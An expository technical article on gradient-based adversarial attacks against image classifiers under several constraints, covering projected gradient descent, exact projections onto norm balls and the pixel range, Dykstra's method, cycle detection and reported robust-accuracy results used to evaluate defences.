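# Gradient projection and orthogonal steps in adversarial attacks under several constraints

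## What a constrained adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model assign the wrong label. The altered input is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hard-to-see changes to photographs and got an image classifier to label every one an ostrich. Researchers now run such attacks mainly to measure robustness, usually as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any permitted change.

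The permitted changes usually have to meet several conditions at once. An altered photograph must stay close to the original, and its pixel values must stay in the valid range. If a second model screens inputs for tampering, the photograph has to get past that model too. Most of these attacks follow gradients step by step, so they need a way to handle the conditions during the search. They can move the altered input back to where the conditions hold after each step, add a penalty for violations, or remove the part of the step that would break a condition.

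### The loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes a vector $x$ of pixel values, here scaled between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values.

The loss $L(x,y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label $y$. With cross-entropy, the common choice, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss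 changes as that value increases. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\langle \nabla_x L,\delta\rangle .$$

Computing this gradient requires access to the model's architecture and weights, and attacks that assume such access are called white-box attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a test against the worst-case adversary. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss computed for one chosen label to make the model predict it.

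### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Most attacks measure size with a p-norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As an example, suppose an image has two pixels and the perturbation is $\delta=(0.03,\,-0.04)$. The last column shows the budgets that *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives as usual for small images.

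| Norm | What it measures | Value for $(0.03, -0.04)$ | Usual budget $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 12 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.04 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |

The perturbed images within a budget form a ball around the original image. In two dimensions, the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square and the $\ell_1$ ball is a square standing on its corner. The balls differ greatly in high dimensions. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 exactly reaches the $\ell_\infty$ limit, but gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96, both far over budget. Changing twelve values from 0 to 1 exactly reaches the $\ell_1$ limit, but the $\ell_\infty$ norm is then about thirty times its budget.

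### Two ways to pose the attack

The maximum-loss problem fixes the budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation inside it:

$$\max_\delta\; L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The minimum-size problem fixes the outcome and looks for the cheapest way to get there:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta)\ne y,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^n ,$$

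where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. The pixel range appears in both.

The minimum-size problem came first, in a targeted version with the $\ell_2$ norm. It is awkward to solve because the predicted label changes abruptly between classes, so the misclassification constraint is not differentiable, as *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, points out. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target label, and searched for a weight at which the label changed. This procedure is exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain that the maximum-loss form is appealing because it swaps the objective and the constraint. The network, which is the difficult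 function, moves into the objective, where an attacker needs only its gradient, and the remaining constraint is a ball, which is convex.

The substitution is imperfect because an input can have a high loss and still be classified correctly. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.3 and every other class less. The label is right, but the cross-entropy is 1.2. If the true class has a probability of 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the label is wrong even though the loss is only 0.8. Some attacks instead use the margin loss, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the true class's score. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong.

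A solution to the minimum-size problem gives more information. If $\delta^\star$ is the smallest perturbation that fools the model on a given input, the model withstands every budget below $\|\delta^\star\|_p$ on that input. Solving the problem for a whole test set gives robust accuracy at every budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue against judging models at a single budget. Researchers commonly rank models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ budget away from the leaderboard's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

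Whichever form an evaluator chooses, a failed search does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the attack may have missed one. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack can miss adversarial examples because it handles the constraints poorly. Croce and Hein found that earlier $\ell_1$ attacks had overestimated robustness partly because they treated the $\ell_1$ ball and the pixel range separately.

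### One iteration of projected gradient descent

The standard method for the maximum-loss problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the basic test of a defence. Despite the name it climbs: it descends on the negative of the loss. One iteration is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_F\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,s(\nabla_x L)\big),$$

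where $\alpha$ is the step size, $s$ turns the gradient into a step direction, and $\Pi_F$ returns the nearest point of the feasible set $F$.

In a two-pixel example, the image is $(0.50,\,0.98)$, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.03, the step size is 0.01 and the current perturbation is $(0.025,\,0.015)$.

1. Gradient: the attacker computes $\nabla_x L$ at the perturbed image and gets, say, $(4.0,\,0.2)$.
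2. Step: for the $\ell_\infty$ norm the direction is the sign of each entry, here $(1,1)$, so the perturbation becomes $(0.035,\,0.025)$.
3. Projection: the first entry exceeds the budget and drops to 0.030. The second is within budget but would push the pixel to 1.005, so it drops to 0.020.

The resulting perturbation is $(0.030,\,0.020)$, which gives the perturbed image $(0.53,\,1.00)$. Two constraints are now active, meaning that they hold with equality. Any further increase in the first pixel would exceed the budget, and any further increase in the second would exceed the pixel range.

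Both pixels moved equally, even though the loss was twenty times more sensitive to the first, because $s$ gives the step that raises the linear approximation most for a given step length. That step depends on the norm that measures length. Under $\ell_\infty$, once one pixel has made a full-sized move, moving the others as far adds no length, so every pixel moves. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) describe the alternatives in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The $\ell_2$ step follows the gradient, and here it is about $(0.0100,\,0.0005)$. The $\ell_1$ step changes only the most sensitive pixel, giving $(0.01,\,0)$, but practical $\ell_1$ attacks spread the change over more pixels because changing one at a time is slow.

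PGD repeats the iteration, often from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five test images. The end points lay far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their conjecture concerned a single norm ball, which is about the easiest constraint to handle, but even there the projection can stall the search. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed that fixed-step PGD often steps out of the ball, is projected back onto its surface and then cycles between the same few points indefinitely. They stopped the attack early when they detected such a cycle. They also report that on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, plain PGD typically comes within one percentage point of the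 robust accuracy found by RobustBench's attack ensemble.

### Two operations called projection

The projection in PGD acts on a point. Point projection replaces a point outside the feasible set by the nearest point inside:

$$\Pi_F(z)=\arg\min_{u\in F}\|u-z\|_2 .$$

Gradient projection acts on a direction, before the step. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $h$ the gradient of a constraint function, it subtracts from $g$ its component along $h$:

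$$g_\perp=g-\frac{\langle g,h\rangle}{\langle h,h\rangle}\,h .$$

What remains is orthogonal to $h$, so a very small step along it leaves the constraint function unchanged.

Suppose the two entries of a perturbation may sum to at most 0.04, and the current perturbation is $(0.03,\,0.01)$, which is at the limit. The constraint gradient is $h=(1,1)$, the loss gradient is $g=(2,1)$, and the attacker steps directly along the loss gradient with $\alpha=0.01$. A plain step leads to $(0.05,\,0.02)$, whose sum is 0.07, and point projection then subtracts 0.015 from each entry to give $(0.035,\,0.005)$. Gradient projection instead changes $g$ to $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ before the step, which then reaches $(0.035,\,0.005)$ without leaving the feasible set.

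Point projection and gradient projection agree here because the constraint is flat. On a curved constraint, a step along $g_\perp$ leaves the surface and needs a correction step to return. Point projection also needs a way to compute the nearest feasible point, and Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, note that no formula exists for most distances beyond the familiar norms. Gradient projection needs only the constraint's gradient, which is available even when the constraint is a neural network. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues uses both methods. It projects every point back into the size budget, and it removes a component from the gradient so that progress against one model does not undo progress against another.

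### Why there are several constraints, and how they combine

Almost every image attack has a size budget and a pixel range. An evaluator concerned with appearance may also limit a perceptual distance. If the attack must evade a detector, a second model that flags suspicious inputs, the detector's score must stay below a threshold. Outside images, the constraints depend on the data. NIST notes that text must keep its meaning, and that features in network traffic and program files depend on one another, so a perturbation from an ordinary image attack usually produces traffic or files that could not exist. Physical attacks, such as stickers on a road sign, must keep working as distance, angle and light change.

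Each condition can take the form $c_i(\delta)\le 0$. When all must hold, the feasible set is the intersection of the individual sets:

$$F=\{\delta: c_1(\delta)\le 0,\;\dots,\;c_m(\delta)\le 0\}.$$

Adding a constraint can only shrink the set of perturbations that satisfy every constraint, so the highest loss the attacker can reach stays the same or falls. The attacker also cannot solve for each constraint separately and keep the best result, because the best perturbation under one constraint may violate another.

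Work on "multiple perturbations" often means a union instead, where a perturbation only has to satisfy one of the conditions. Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against an attacker who may use the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.03, the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 or the $\ell_1$ ball of radius 12. Their best model kept 47.0% accuracy against the union, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. A perturbation of 0.03 in every pixel value belongs to this union but lies far outside the intersection of the same three balls. Each set added to a union gives the attacker more freedom, and the attacker can run one attack per ball and keep the most damaging result. Strictly, the attacker faces a union of intersections, because perturbations in every ball must also keep the pixels within their valid range.

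### Norms and perceptual metrics do not measure visibility

The size budget is meant to keep the change unnoticed, or at least to preserve the content of the image, but no norm measures either of these. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, yet every value changes by the maximum amount. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotations and translations as similar examples, and adds that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the change is small in norm. Closeness in a p-norm is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states. Carlini and Wagner said in 2016 that no distance metric perfectly captures human similarity, and used the norms because earlier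 work had.

That habit was widespread. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, of which 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had. It also compared candidate measures with human judgements, and cautions against pixel norms, SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure) and distances between neural-network features. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) also found that norms do not correlate with human judgement. It introduced a public database of people's fidelity ratings and used it to test fifteen possible replacements.

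LPIPS, a learned distance computed from a network's features, was designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, but an attacker can fool it like any other network. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes perturbations too faint for people to notice that reverse a metric's ranking of two images by closeness to a reference. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), a search inside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 found images with a large LPIPS distance from the originals. A perturbation can therefore stay within a strict norm budget but exceed a perceptual one, and only human viewers can determine whether it is visible.

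## Projecting the perturbation onto a norm ball and the pixel range together

PGD projects after every step, so an error in the projection recurs at each iteration. Projecting onto the pixel range alone is simple, as is projecting onto the ball alone for the usual norms. Finding the nearest point that satisfies both constraints can be harder, so some attacks have instead done the two projections in turn.

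Let the proposal $v$ be the perturbation after the gradient step and before any projection. The pixel range restricts the perturbation to the box $-x_i\le\delta_i\le 1-x_i$. This box contains the zero perturbation because the original image is valid, and every norm ball contains it too.

### One clip for the $\ell_\infty$ ball

The $\ell_\infty$ ball is itself a box, with the interval from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ for every pixel value. Its intersection with the pixel range is therefore another box:

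$$\max(-\varepsilon,\,-x_i)\;\le\;\delta_i\;\le\;\min(\varepsilon,\,1-x_i).$$

Clipping each entry of $v$ to its interval gives the nearest feasible point. For the image $(0.50,\,0.98)$ and the budget of 0.03 used earlier, the intervals are $[-0.03,\,0.03]$ and $[-0.03,\,0.02]$. Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the ball and to the pixel range gives the same point in either order. The squared distance is a sum over pixels, so each pixel can be handled separately, and clipping a number to two overlapping intervals in turn always gives the nearest point in their overlap.

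### Why the order matters for the $\ell_2$ ball

Projecting a proposal $v$ from outside the $\ell_2$ ball onto it multiplies every entry by the same factor, $\varepsilon/\|v\|_2$, so the change to each pixel depends on the proposed changes to the others. Suppose the image is $(0.9,\,0.5)$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the proposal is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1. The first pixel can rise by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.5.

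If the attacker projects onto the ball first, scaling halves the proposal to $(0.3,\,0.4)$ and clipping then reduces the first entry to 0.1. If the attacker clips to the box first, the result is $(0.1,\,0.5)$, which has length 0.510, and scaling then shrinks both entries by about 2%. Neither order gives the feasible point nearest to the proposal.

| Method | Result | Length | Distance from the proposal |
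|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, then box | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Box, then ball | (0.098, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.590 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.588 |

The exact solution has the form

$$z_i=\operatorname{clip}(s\,v_i,\,-x_i,\,1-x_i),$$

with one factor $s$ for all pixels. If the clipped proposal already fits in the ball, $s$ is 1. Otherwise $s$ is the value at which the clipped result has length exactly $\varepsilon$, and a one-dimensional search finds it. Here it is about 0.61. Projecting onto the ball first amounts to using this formula with $s=0.5$, the right factor only if the clip removes nothing. The clip does remove something, and part of the budget goes unused. Projecting onto the box first wastes no budget in this example, but the scaling pulls the first pixel slightly off its limit, although the proposal lies far beyond that limit.

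Liang and colleagues show that clipping to the box and scaling to the ball produce a feasible point in either order. Clipping never moves an entry of the perturbation away from zero, so it cannot lengthen the perturbation. Scaling shrinks every entry and keeps its sign, so it cannot push a pixel out of range. They also observed that box-then-ball approximates the exact projection much better than ball-then-box.

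At the usual $\ell_2$ budget, the errors are probably small for most images. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.009, so only pixels that start very near 0 or 1 reach a limit. The usual $\ell_1$ budget of 12 is much larger, and Croce and Hein identify $\ell_1$ as the norm for which the box changes the feasible set most.

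### The exact projection for the $\ell_1$ ball

Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the lower and upper limits for entry $i$, here $-x_i$ and $1-x_i$. The attacker needs to solve

$$\min_z\;\tfrac12\|z-v\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z\|_1\le\varepsilon,\;\; l_i\le z_i\le u_i .$$

The budget is the only constraint that links the pixels. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, which acts as a price per unit of $\ell_1$ norm, moves it into the objective. Each pixel then has a problem of its own:

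$$\min_{l_i\le z_i\le u_i}\;\tfrac12(z_i-v_i)^2+\lambda|z_i| .$$

Without the limits, the answer is to move $v_i$ towards zero by $\lambda$ and stop at zero if it gets there, an operation called soft thresholding. The function is convex, so if that point lies outside the interval, the best permitted value is the nearer end. The solution is therefore a soft threshold followed by a clip:

$$z_i(\lambda)=\operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\;l_i,\;u_i\big).$$

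Only $\lambda$ remains unknown. If the clipped proposal fits the budget at $\lambda=0$, it is the projection. Otherwise, the attacker needs a value of $\lambda$ at which the total $\sum_i|z_i(\lambda)|$ equals $\varepsilon$. This total falls continuously as $\lambda$ rises.

Croce and Hein find $\lambda$ by sorting. Let $\gamma_i$ be how far pixel $i$ can move in the direction of $v_i$ before it leaves the pixel range. As $\lambda$ rises, the pixel's perturbation starts to shrink from this limit at $\lambda = |v_i|-\gamma_i$ and reaches zero at $\lambda = |v_i|$. Between these breakpoints, the total perturbation is linear in $\lambda$. The attacker sorts all the breakpoints, goes through them until the total drops below the budget, and solves one linear equation in the last segment. The running time grows as $d\log d$ for $d$ pixel values, as it does for the $\ell_1$ ball alone, so the exact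 projection takes almost no extra time.

Bisection works too. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, start with the interval from 0 to the largest $|v_i|$, at which the total is zero, and halve it 32 times.

For the same image $(0.9,\,0.5)$ and an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.6, the proposal $(0.6,\,0.5)$ is too large, with a norm of 1.1. Projecting onto the ball alone subtracts 0.25 from each entry, which gives $(0.35,\,0.25)$, and the clip then cuts the first entry to 0.1. The result, $(0.1,\,0.25)$, has a norm of only 0.35. The exact projection is $(0.1,\,0.5)$, which uses the full budget. Clipping the proposal already reduces its norm to 0.6, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the second entry stays at 0.5.

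Clipping first and then projecting onto the ball would also have worked here, but it doesn't in general. With a budget of 0.4, clipping again gives $(0.1,\,0.5)$, and the ball projection then subtracts 0.1 from both entries to give $(0,\,0.4)$, which removes the change to the first pixel. In the exact solution, the first pixel stays at its limit and the whole reduction comes from the second, so $0.1+(0.5-\lambda)=0.4$. This gives $\lambda=0.2$ and the result $(0.1,\,0.3)$, which is 0.54 from the proposal, while $(0,\,0.4)$ is 0.61 from it.

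The same formula accommodates a limit on how far any single value may change. If no entry may exceed $c$ in size, only the ends of the intervals change:

$$l_i=\max(-c,\,-x_i),\qquad u_i=\min(c,\,1-x_i).$$

Shirian and colleagues use this projection to vary the cap while holding the $\ell_1$ budget fixed. With a cap of 0.2 in the last example, the limits become 0.1 and 0.2, and the projection returns $(0.1,\,0.2)$. This uses only 0.3 of the 0.4 budget because both coordinates have reached their limits. On real images the budget usually remains the tighter limit. A cap of 2/255 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image still allows a total change of about 24 if no pixel is near the end of its range.

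### What ball-then-box projection loses

Before Croce and Hein's work, two $\ell_1$ versions of PGD, SLIDE (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) and the attack by Maini and colleagues, projected onto the ball and then clipped. Croce and Hein prove that the $\ell_1$ norm of the resulting perturbation is never larger than that of the exact projection, and is strictly smaller under fairly weak conditions.

When the ball projection leaves some pixels out of range, clipping them lowers the $\ell_1$ norm by exactly the amount removed, and the sequential method does not return that amount to the other pixels. If the exact projection uses the full budget, it therefore has the larger norm. If it does not, then $\lambda$ is 0, so the exact projection only clips the proposal, while the sequential method also shrinks the entries.

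Both methods leave a feasible perturbation where it is, so the attack can still reach every feasible point, although Croce and Hein describe the effect as hiding part of the feasible set. The problem arises when a step leaves the set and has to be projected back. To measure it, they drew random images and starting points, took a step from each and projected the result with both methods. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the $\ell_1$ ball, while the sequential method ended far inside it when the step changed fewer than about 50 values.

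Clipping to the pixel range removes the most from sparse steps, because they move each value further. SLIDE, for example, changes the top 1% of values, about 31 on a CIFAR-10 image. A step of $\ell_1$ length 12 moves each value by about 0.39 when spread over 31 values, but by only 0.02 when spread over 614. A move of 0.39 often overshoots the pixel range, and the clip then removes much of it.

### The steepest step when both constraints hold

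The box also changes which direction is best. With the $\ell_1$ ball alone, the steepest step puts the whole budget on the most sensitive pixel. This is impossible with a budget of 12, because no pixel value can change by more than 1.

Croce and Hein derive the best perturbation of the original image under both constraints. The attacker ranks the pixels from largest to smallest gradient entry, ignoring sign, and moves each in turn to its limit until the budget runs out, so the last pixel may move only part of the way. For the image $(0.9,\,0.5)$, a budget of 0.6 and the gradient $(4,\,2)$, the first pixel changes by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. The predicted gain in loss is $4\times0.1+2\times0.5=1.4$. Putting the full 0.6 on the first pixel and clipping afterwards would gain only 0.4.

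The number of pixels changed in this step depends on how far each one can move before reaching the limit of its range. If pixel values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average distance is one half, so the attacker needs to change roughly $2\varepsilon$ pixels to use a budget of $\varepsilon$. Croce and Hein calculate an expected 24.67 pixels for a budget of 12. Pixel values in real images are not uniformly distributed, so this is only a guide, but it gives a reason for the less sparse steps that SLIDE and Maini and colleagues had adopted for speed.

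Changing 25 out of 3,072 values per step would still be slow, since attacks often run for only 100 iterations. The attack that Croce and Hein built, $\ell_1$-APGD, therefore starts with broad steps and narrows them. It has four main components:

1. **Projection:** every iteration uses the exact projection onto the ball and the box.
2. **Sparsity:** the first steps change a fifth of all pixel values. At regular checkpoints, 4% of the iterations apart, the attack counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the number for the next steps to two thirds of that count.
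3. **Step size:** it starts at $\varepsilon$. When the sparsity has stopped changing much, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of $\varepsilon/10$. When the steps are still becoming sparser, it resets the step size to $\varepsilon$ and restarts from the best point found.
4. **Shrinking budget:** in the stronger version, 30% of the iterations use a budget of $3\varepsilon$, 30% use $2\varepsilon$ and the last 40% use $\varepsilon$. The most damaging points probably lie on low-dimensional edges of the feasible set, which take many iterations to find, but the same points lie in the interior of a larger ball.

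### How much the exact projection gains

Croce and Hein ran three attacks with each projection on two CIFAR-10 models: SLIDE, the attack by Maini and colleagues, and their own $\ell_1$-APGD. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and large for $\ell_1$-APGD, and it was clearest on a model trained to resist $\ell_2$ perturbations. Of their comparisons described here, only this one isolates the effect of the projection.

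Differences between complete attacks are larger, but they combine the effects of the projection, the adaptive sparsity and the shrinking budget. The figures below are robust accuracies (%) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 12 and 100 iterations. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Model | SLIDE | $\ell_1$-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\ell_1$-APGD examples | 66.6 | 61.3 |
| Trained on three norms by Maini and colleagues (the "MSD" model) | 53.2 | 49.7 |
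| Trained for $\ell_2$ robustness | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| Trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| Defence with uninformative gradients | 33.3 | 41.4 |

The last row is the one exception among the twelve models they tested. That defence interferes with the gradient and makes it misleading, which a better projection cannot correct. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced the model's accuracy to 20.2%. It also needed the exact projection. Its usual method, which places a candidate on the surface of the ball and clips it, worked poorly for the $\ell_1$ norm, so Croce and Hein enlarged each update and projected the result exactly.

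They then combined $\ell_1$-APGD with other attacks into an $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack and compared its results with the robust accuracies reported in earlier work. Robust accuracy fell from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5% for two models by Maini and colleagues, and from 59.6% to 7.6% for another defence. A better projection can hardly explain the last drop, and the original evaluation was more likely weak in several ways.

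Training on a weak attack's perturbations can also give a false impression of robustness. Croce and Hein trained a classifier on perturbations from a ten-step SLIDE attack. After about 4,000 training iterations, the model still resisted SLIDE but had almost no accuracy left against $\ell_1$-APGD. A model trained on ten-step $\ell_1$-APGD perturbations avoided this problem and kept 60.3% accuracy against the full ensemble. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's fixed sparsity caused the failure, because it limits training to one kind of perturbation.

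### Alternating projections and Dykstra's method

Each joint formula above reduces the problem to one unknown. Other combinations, such as a norm ball, a box and several linear rules between features, may have no convenient joint formula even though each set has a simple projection. The classical remedy is alternating projections, in which the attacker projects onto each set in turn and repeats the cycle. If the sets are closed and convex and have a point in common, the sequence converges to some point in their intersection.

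That point need not be the nearest one. The ball-then-box method is one round of alternating projections, and in the $\ell_2$ example more rounds would not help. The first round ends at $(0.1,\,0.4)$, which already lies in both sets, so later projections don't move it. The nearest point in both sets is $(0.1,\,0.490)$.

Dykstra's method, an algorithm for finding the nearest point in an intersection of convex sets, corrects this by remembering what each projection removed. Before projecting onto a set again, the attacker adds back the displacement from the previous projection onto that set. For two sets $C$ and $D$, with $z_0=v$ and $p_0=q_0=0$, one round is

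$$\begin{aligned}
y_{k+1}&=\Pi_C(z_k+p_k), & p_{k+1}&=z_k+p_k-y_{k+1},\\
z_{k+1}&=\Pi_D(y_{k+1}+q_k), & q_{k+1}&=y_{k+1}+q_k-z_{k+1}.
\end{aligned}$$

In the $\ell_2$ example, let $C$ be the ball and $D$ the box. The first round gives $(0.1,\,0.4)$ as before, and its ball projection removes $(0.3,\,0.4)$ from the proposal. The second round adds this back to get $(0.4,\,0.8)$, projects the result onto the ball to get $(0.224,\,0.447)$, and ends at $(0.1,\,0.447)$ after the box projection. In the following rounds, the first entry stays at 0.1 and the second rises to 0.473, 0.483, 0.487 and 0.489 as it approaches 0.490.

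Convergence can be uneven. With the box first, the same calculation returns $(0.098,\,0.490)$ for about thirty rounds before the result changes, because the stored displacements must first shrink enough to change the outcome of the clip. A program that stops when two successive results agree would therefore stop too early. Projecting onto simple sets takes little compute compared with a gradient through a large network, so dozens of rounds per step may be practical. But the guarantee requires convex sets, and a limit on a perceptual distance computed by a neural network generally gives a set that is neither convex nor easy to project onto.

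### Projecting onto a decision boundary and the box

In the minimum-size problem, the difficult constraint is that the model must misclassify the image. The fast adaptive boundary attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, linearises this constraint, as Liang and colleagues describe. It replaces the curved boundary between two classes with a hyperplane, computed from the gradient of the difference between their scores at the current perturbation. It then projects onto the intersection of this hyperplane and the pixel range to find the next point. Because the real boundary is curved, the attack has to repeat the procedure with a new gradient at the new point.

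Write the hyperplane as $\langle a,\delta\rangle=b$, where $a$ is the gradient of the score difference. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the smallest perturbation on it that also respects the pixel range is

$$\delta_i=\operatorname{clip}(\mu\,a_i,\,-x_i,\,1-x_i),$$

where $\mu$ is the one unknown, chosen so that the clipped result satisfies the equation.

For the image $(0.9,\,0.5)$, let the hyperplane be $2\delta_1+\delta_2=0.5$. If we ignore the box, the smallest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane is $(0.2,\,0.1)$. Clipping it to the box gives $(0.1,\,0.1)$, which no longer reaches the hyperplane because $2\delta_1+\delta_2$ is only 0.3. The exact solution has $\mu=0.3$ and is $(0.1,\,0.3)$, where a larger change to the second pixel compensates for the limit on the first.

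The mistake is more serious than with a norm ball, where clipping can leave some of the budget unused but cannot exceed it, because the ball contains zero. Here, a zero perturbation gives the original, correctly classified image, so clipping entries towards zero moves the image back towards the correct label. The intersection can also be empty. In this example, no valid image satisfies the equation if its right side exceeds 0.7.

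Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane follows the same rule as the steepest step. The attacker moves pixels to their limits one after another, starting with the most sensitive, but stops when the perturbation reaches the hyperplane rather than when the budget runs out.

An attack designed to find small perturbations can fail to find one within a given budget. In the 100-iteration tests by Croce and Hein, the fast adaptive boundary attack reduced the accuracy of the $\ell_2$-trained model in the table above to 37.0%, while $\ell_1$-APGD reduced it to 27.1%.

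### Cycles in sign-gradient PGD

Even with an exact projection, PGD's fixed-size steps under the $\ell_\infty$ norm can trap the search in a cycle. Suppose the budget is 0.03, the step size is 0.01, and the loss would be highest at the perturbation $(0.05,\,0.004)$, outside the ball. The first entry reaches 0.03 and stays there, since the projection undoes every further increase. If the second entry is at 0, its gradient is positive and the step takes it to 0.01, where the gradient is negative and the next step takes it back to 0. The attack then alternates between $(0.03,\,0)$ and $(0.03,\,0.01)$ for the rest of its iterations.

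In this version of PGD, each point depends only on the one before it, so if the attack returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same sequence. If no point in that sequence fooled the model, further steps won't either. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a hash of each perturbation and stop the attack when a hash recurs. They also stop it as soon as the model makes an error, a check they say is missing from the standard implementations in three popular software libraries.

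They tested twelve defended models from RobustBench with up to 1,000 iterations per image and a step size of a quarter of the budget. Stopping at a cycle left every model's robust accuracy exactly as plain PGD had measured it. The saving varied widely:

| Data set | Models tested | Reduction in iterations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | about 90–92% for four, 42% for one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
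| CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes | 4 | about 96% for two, under 2% for two |

On one ImageNet model, the total fell from 29.1 million iterations to 2.7 million. Almost all of the reduction comes from images on which the attack fails, because successful attacks are usually quick. When PGD succeeded, the median number of iterations was two or three, depending on the model. For two CIFAR-100 models, the median on the images where PGD failed was still the full 1,000 iterations, so the attack found no cycle on most of them.

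The attack can use the saved iterations to restart from new random points, but this helped little. On seven CIFAR models, with 500 iterations in total, restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points compared with a single run, and on two of the models it raised robust accuracy very slightly.

APGD, the adaptive method in AutoAttack for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, uses momentum and a changing step size, partly to avoid cycles. Doldo and colleagues nevertheless found that fixed-step PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on five of those seven models, by more than 11 points on two of them. The comparison may not be like for like, because PGD as they define it projects onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball without enforcing the pixel range, while APGD keeps the pixels valid. If their experiments followed that definition, PGD searched a larger set. The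 argument about cycles would still hold if the pixel range were enforced, because clipping also depends only on the current point, but the amount of computation saved might change.

Attacks without such a stopping test usually run for a fixed number of iterations, which can also be too few. Liang and colleagues gave APGD and the fast adaptive boundary attack more iterations than AutoAttack's default on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The iteration at which each attack found its best result varied greatly from image to image and often came after the default limit. Even the extended limits of 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the ImageNet subset were sometimes too low.

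## Penalty terms, Lagrange multipliers and general constrained solvers

An attacker has no practical projection for a limit on SSIM or LPIPS, or for a rule that the ratio of two features may not exceed a third feature. If the attacker can compute such a constraint's value and gradient, they can add the constraint to the objective or give the whole problem to a general solver. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025), which uses attacks to optimise over neural networks, reports that no available attack solver supported input constraints, so it relies on an inexact relaxation.

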